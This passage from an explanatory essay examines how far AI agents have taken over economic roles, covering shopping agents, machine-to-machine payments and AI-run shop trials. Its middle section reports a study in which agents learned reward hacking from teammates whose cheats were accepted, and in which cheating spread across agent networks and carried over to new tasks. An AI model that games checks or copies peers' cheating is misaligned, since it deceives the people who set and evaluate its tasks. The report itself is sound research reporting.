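Agents have also begun to make purchases for the public. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival to Dots, in a month and a half.

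That figure counts accounts rather than purchases, and people may use these agents mainly for email. A person who shops through an agent is still the buyer. She pays, uses what arrives, and can disconnect her accounts. But she may give up choosing between products, and if her agent takes the first offer it sees, sellers will notice this before she does.

Programs can also pay other programs. A standard called x402, introduced by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in 2025, lets an agent pay for data or computing time as part of the request for it, with no account and no person present. The number of such payments could become enormous, but it would be poor evidence of whom the economy serves. An agent that plans a $500 trip for its owner might make 1,000 tiny payments, worth $1 in total, for weather reports, maps and reviews. More than 99 percent of the transactions would then be between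 machines, even though all of them were for a person's trip.

### Does cheating spread?

If machines traded without human courts or regulators, they would have to stop one another from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) suggests that today's agents might instead lead one another to cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and registered his plans in advance. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

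Rejecting a cheat did little to deter other agents from cheating, and agents also carried the habit over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

These agents were teammates, and a cheat that fools the person who set a task can benefit the whole team. When agents trade with each other, fraud by one harms another, who then has a reason to object. But objecting achieved nothing in the simulated vending business, where no one had the power to punish fraud. AI agents could perhaps build their own courts and credit records, as people did. The agents in these experiments didn't, but most had little time to try.

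### Which roles did people keep?

Each test removed people from some of the four roles and left them in others:

| Test | Workers | Buyers | Owners | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | People stocked the machines | People | People | Mostly AI, but people checked purchases and stepped in |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | People served customers | People | People | Mostly AI, but people stepped in |
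| Online companies | AI | People | People | AI, under rules that people set |
| Simulated vending machine and software company | AI | Simulated | No real property | AI, under rules that people set |
| Project Deal | AI haggled, people swapped the goods | People | People | AI, after an interview with each owner |
| Magentic Marketplace | AI | AI, for invented customers | No real property | AI, under rules that people set |
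| Dots and Muse | AI does the shopping | People | People | AI, within limits that users set |

Agents have gone furthest in taking over day-to-day decisions. They have also replaced some workers, but only inside the business itself, since the online companies still relied on banks, advertising platforms and web hosts that employ people. No test removed human owners from a real business, and the only tests without human buyers had no real goods or services for sale.

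So even a very profitable AI-run shop would be little evidence that machines could do without human customers. A closer test would be a robot mine supplying a robot smelter, with AI agents on both sides agreeing on the price and settling disputes. This should be easier in one way than running a shop, because the smelter's agent can specify exactly what ore it needs, while Luna had to guess what people in San Francisco might like. But agents would also have to keep heavy machinery working for years, and those in these trials have not yet run a café successfully.
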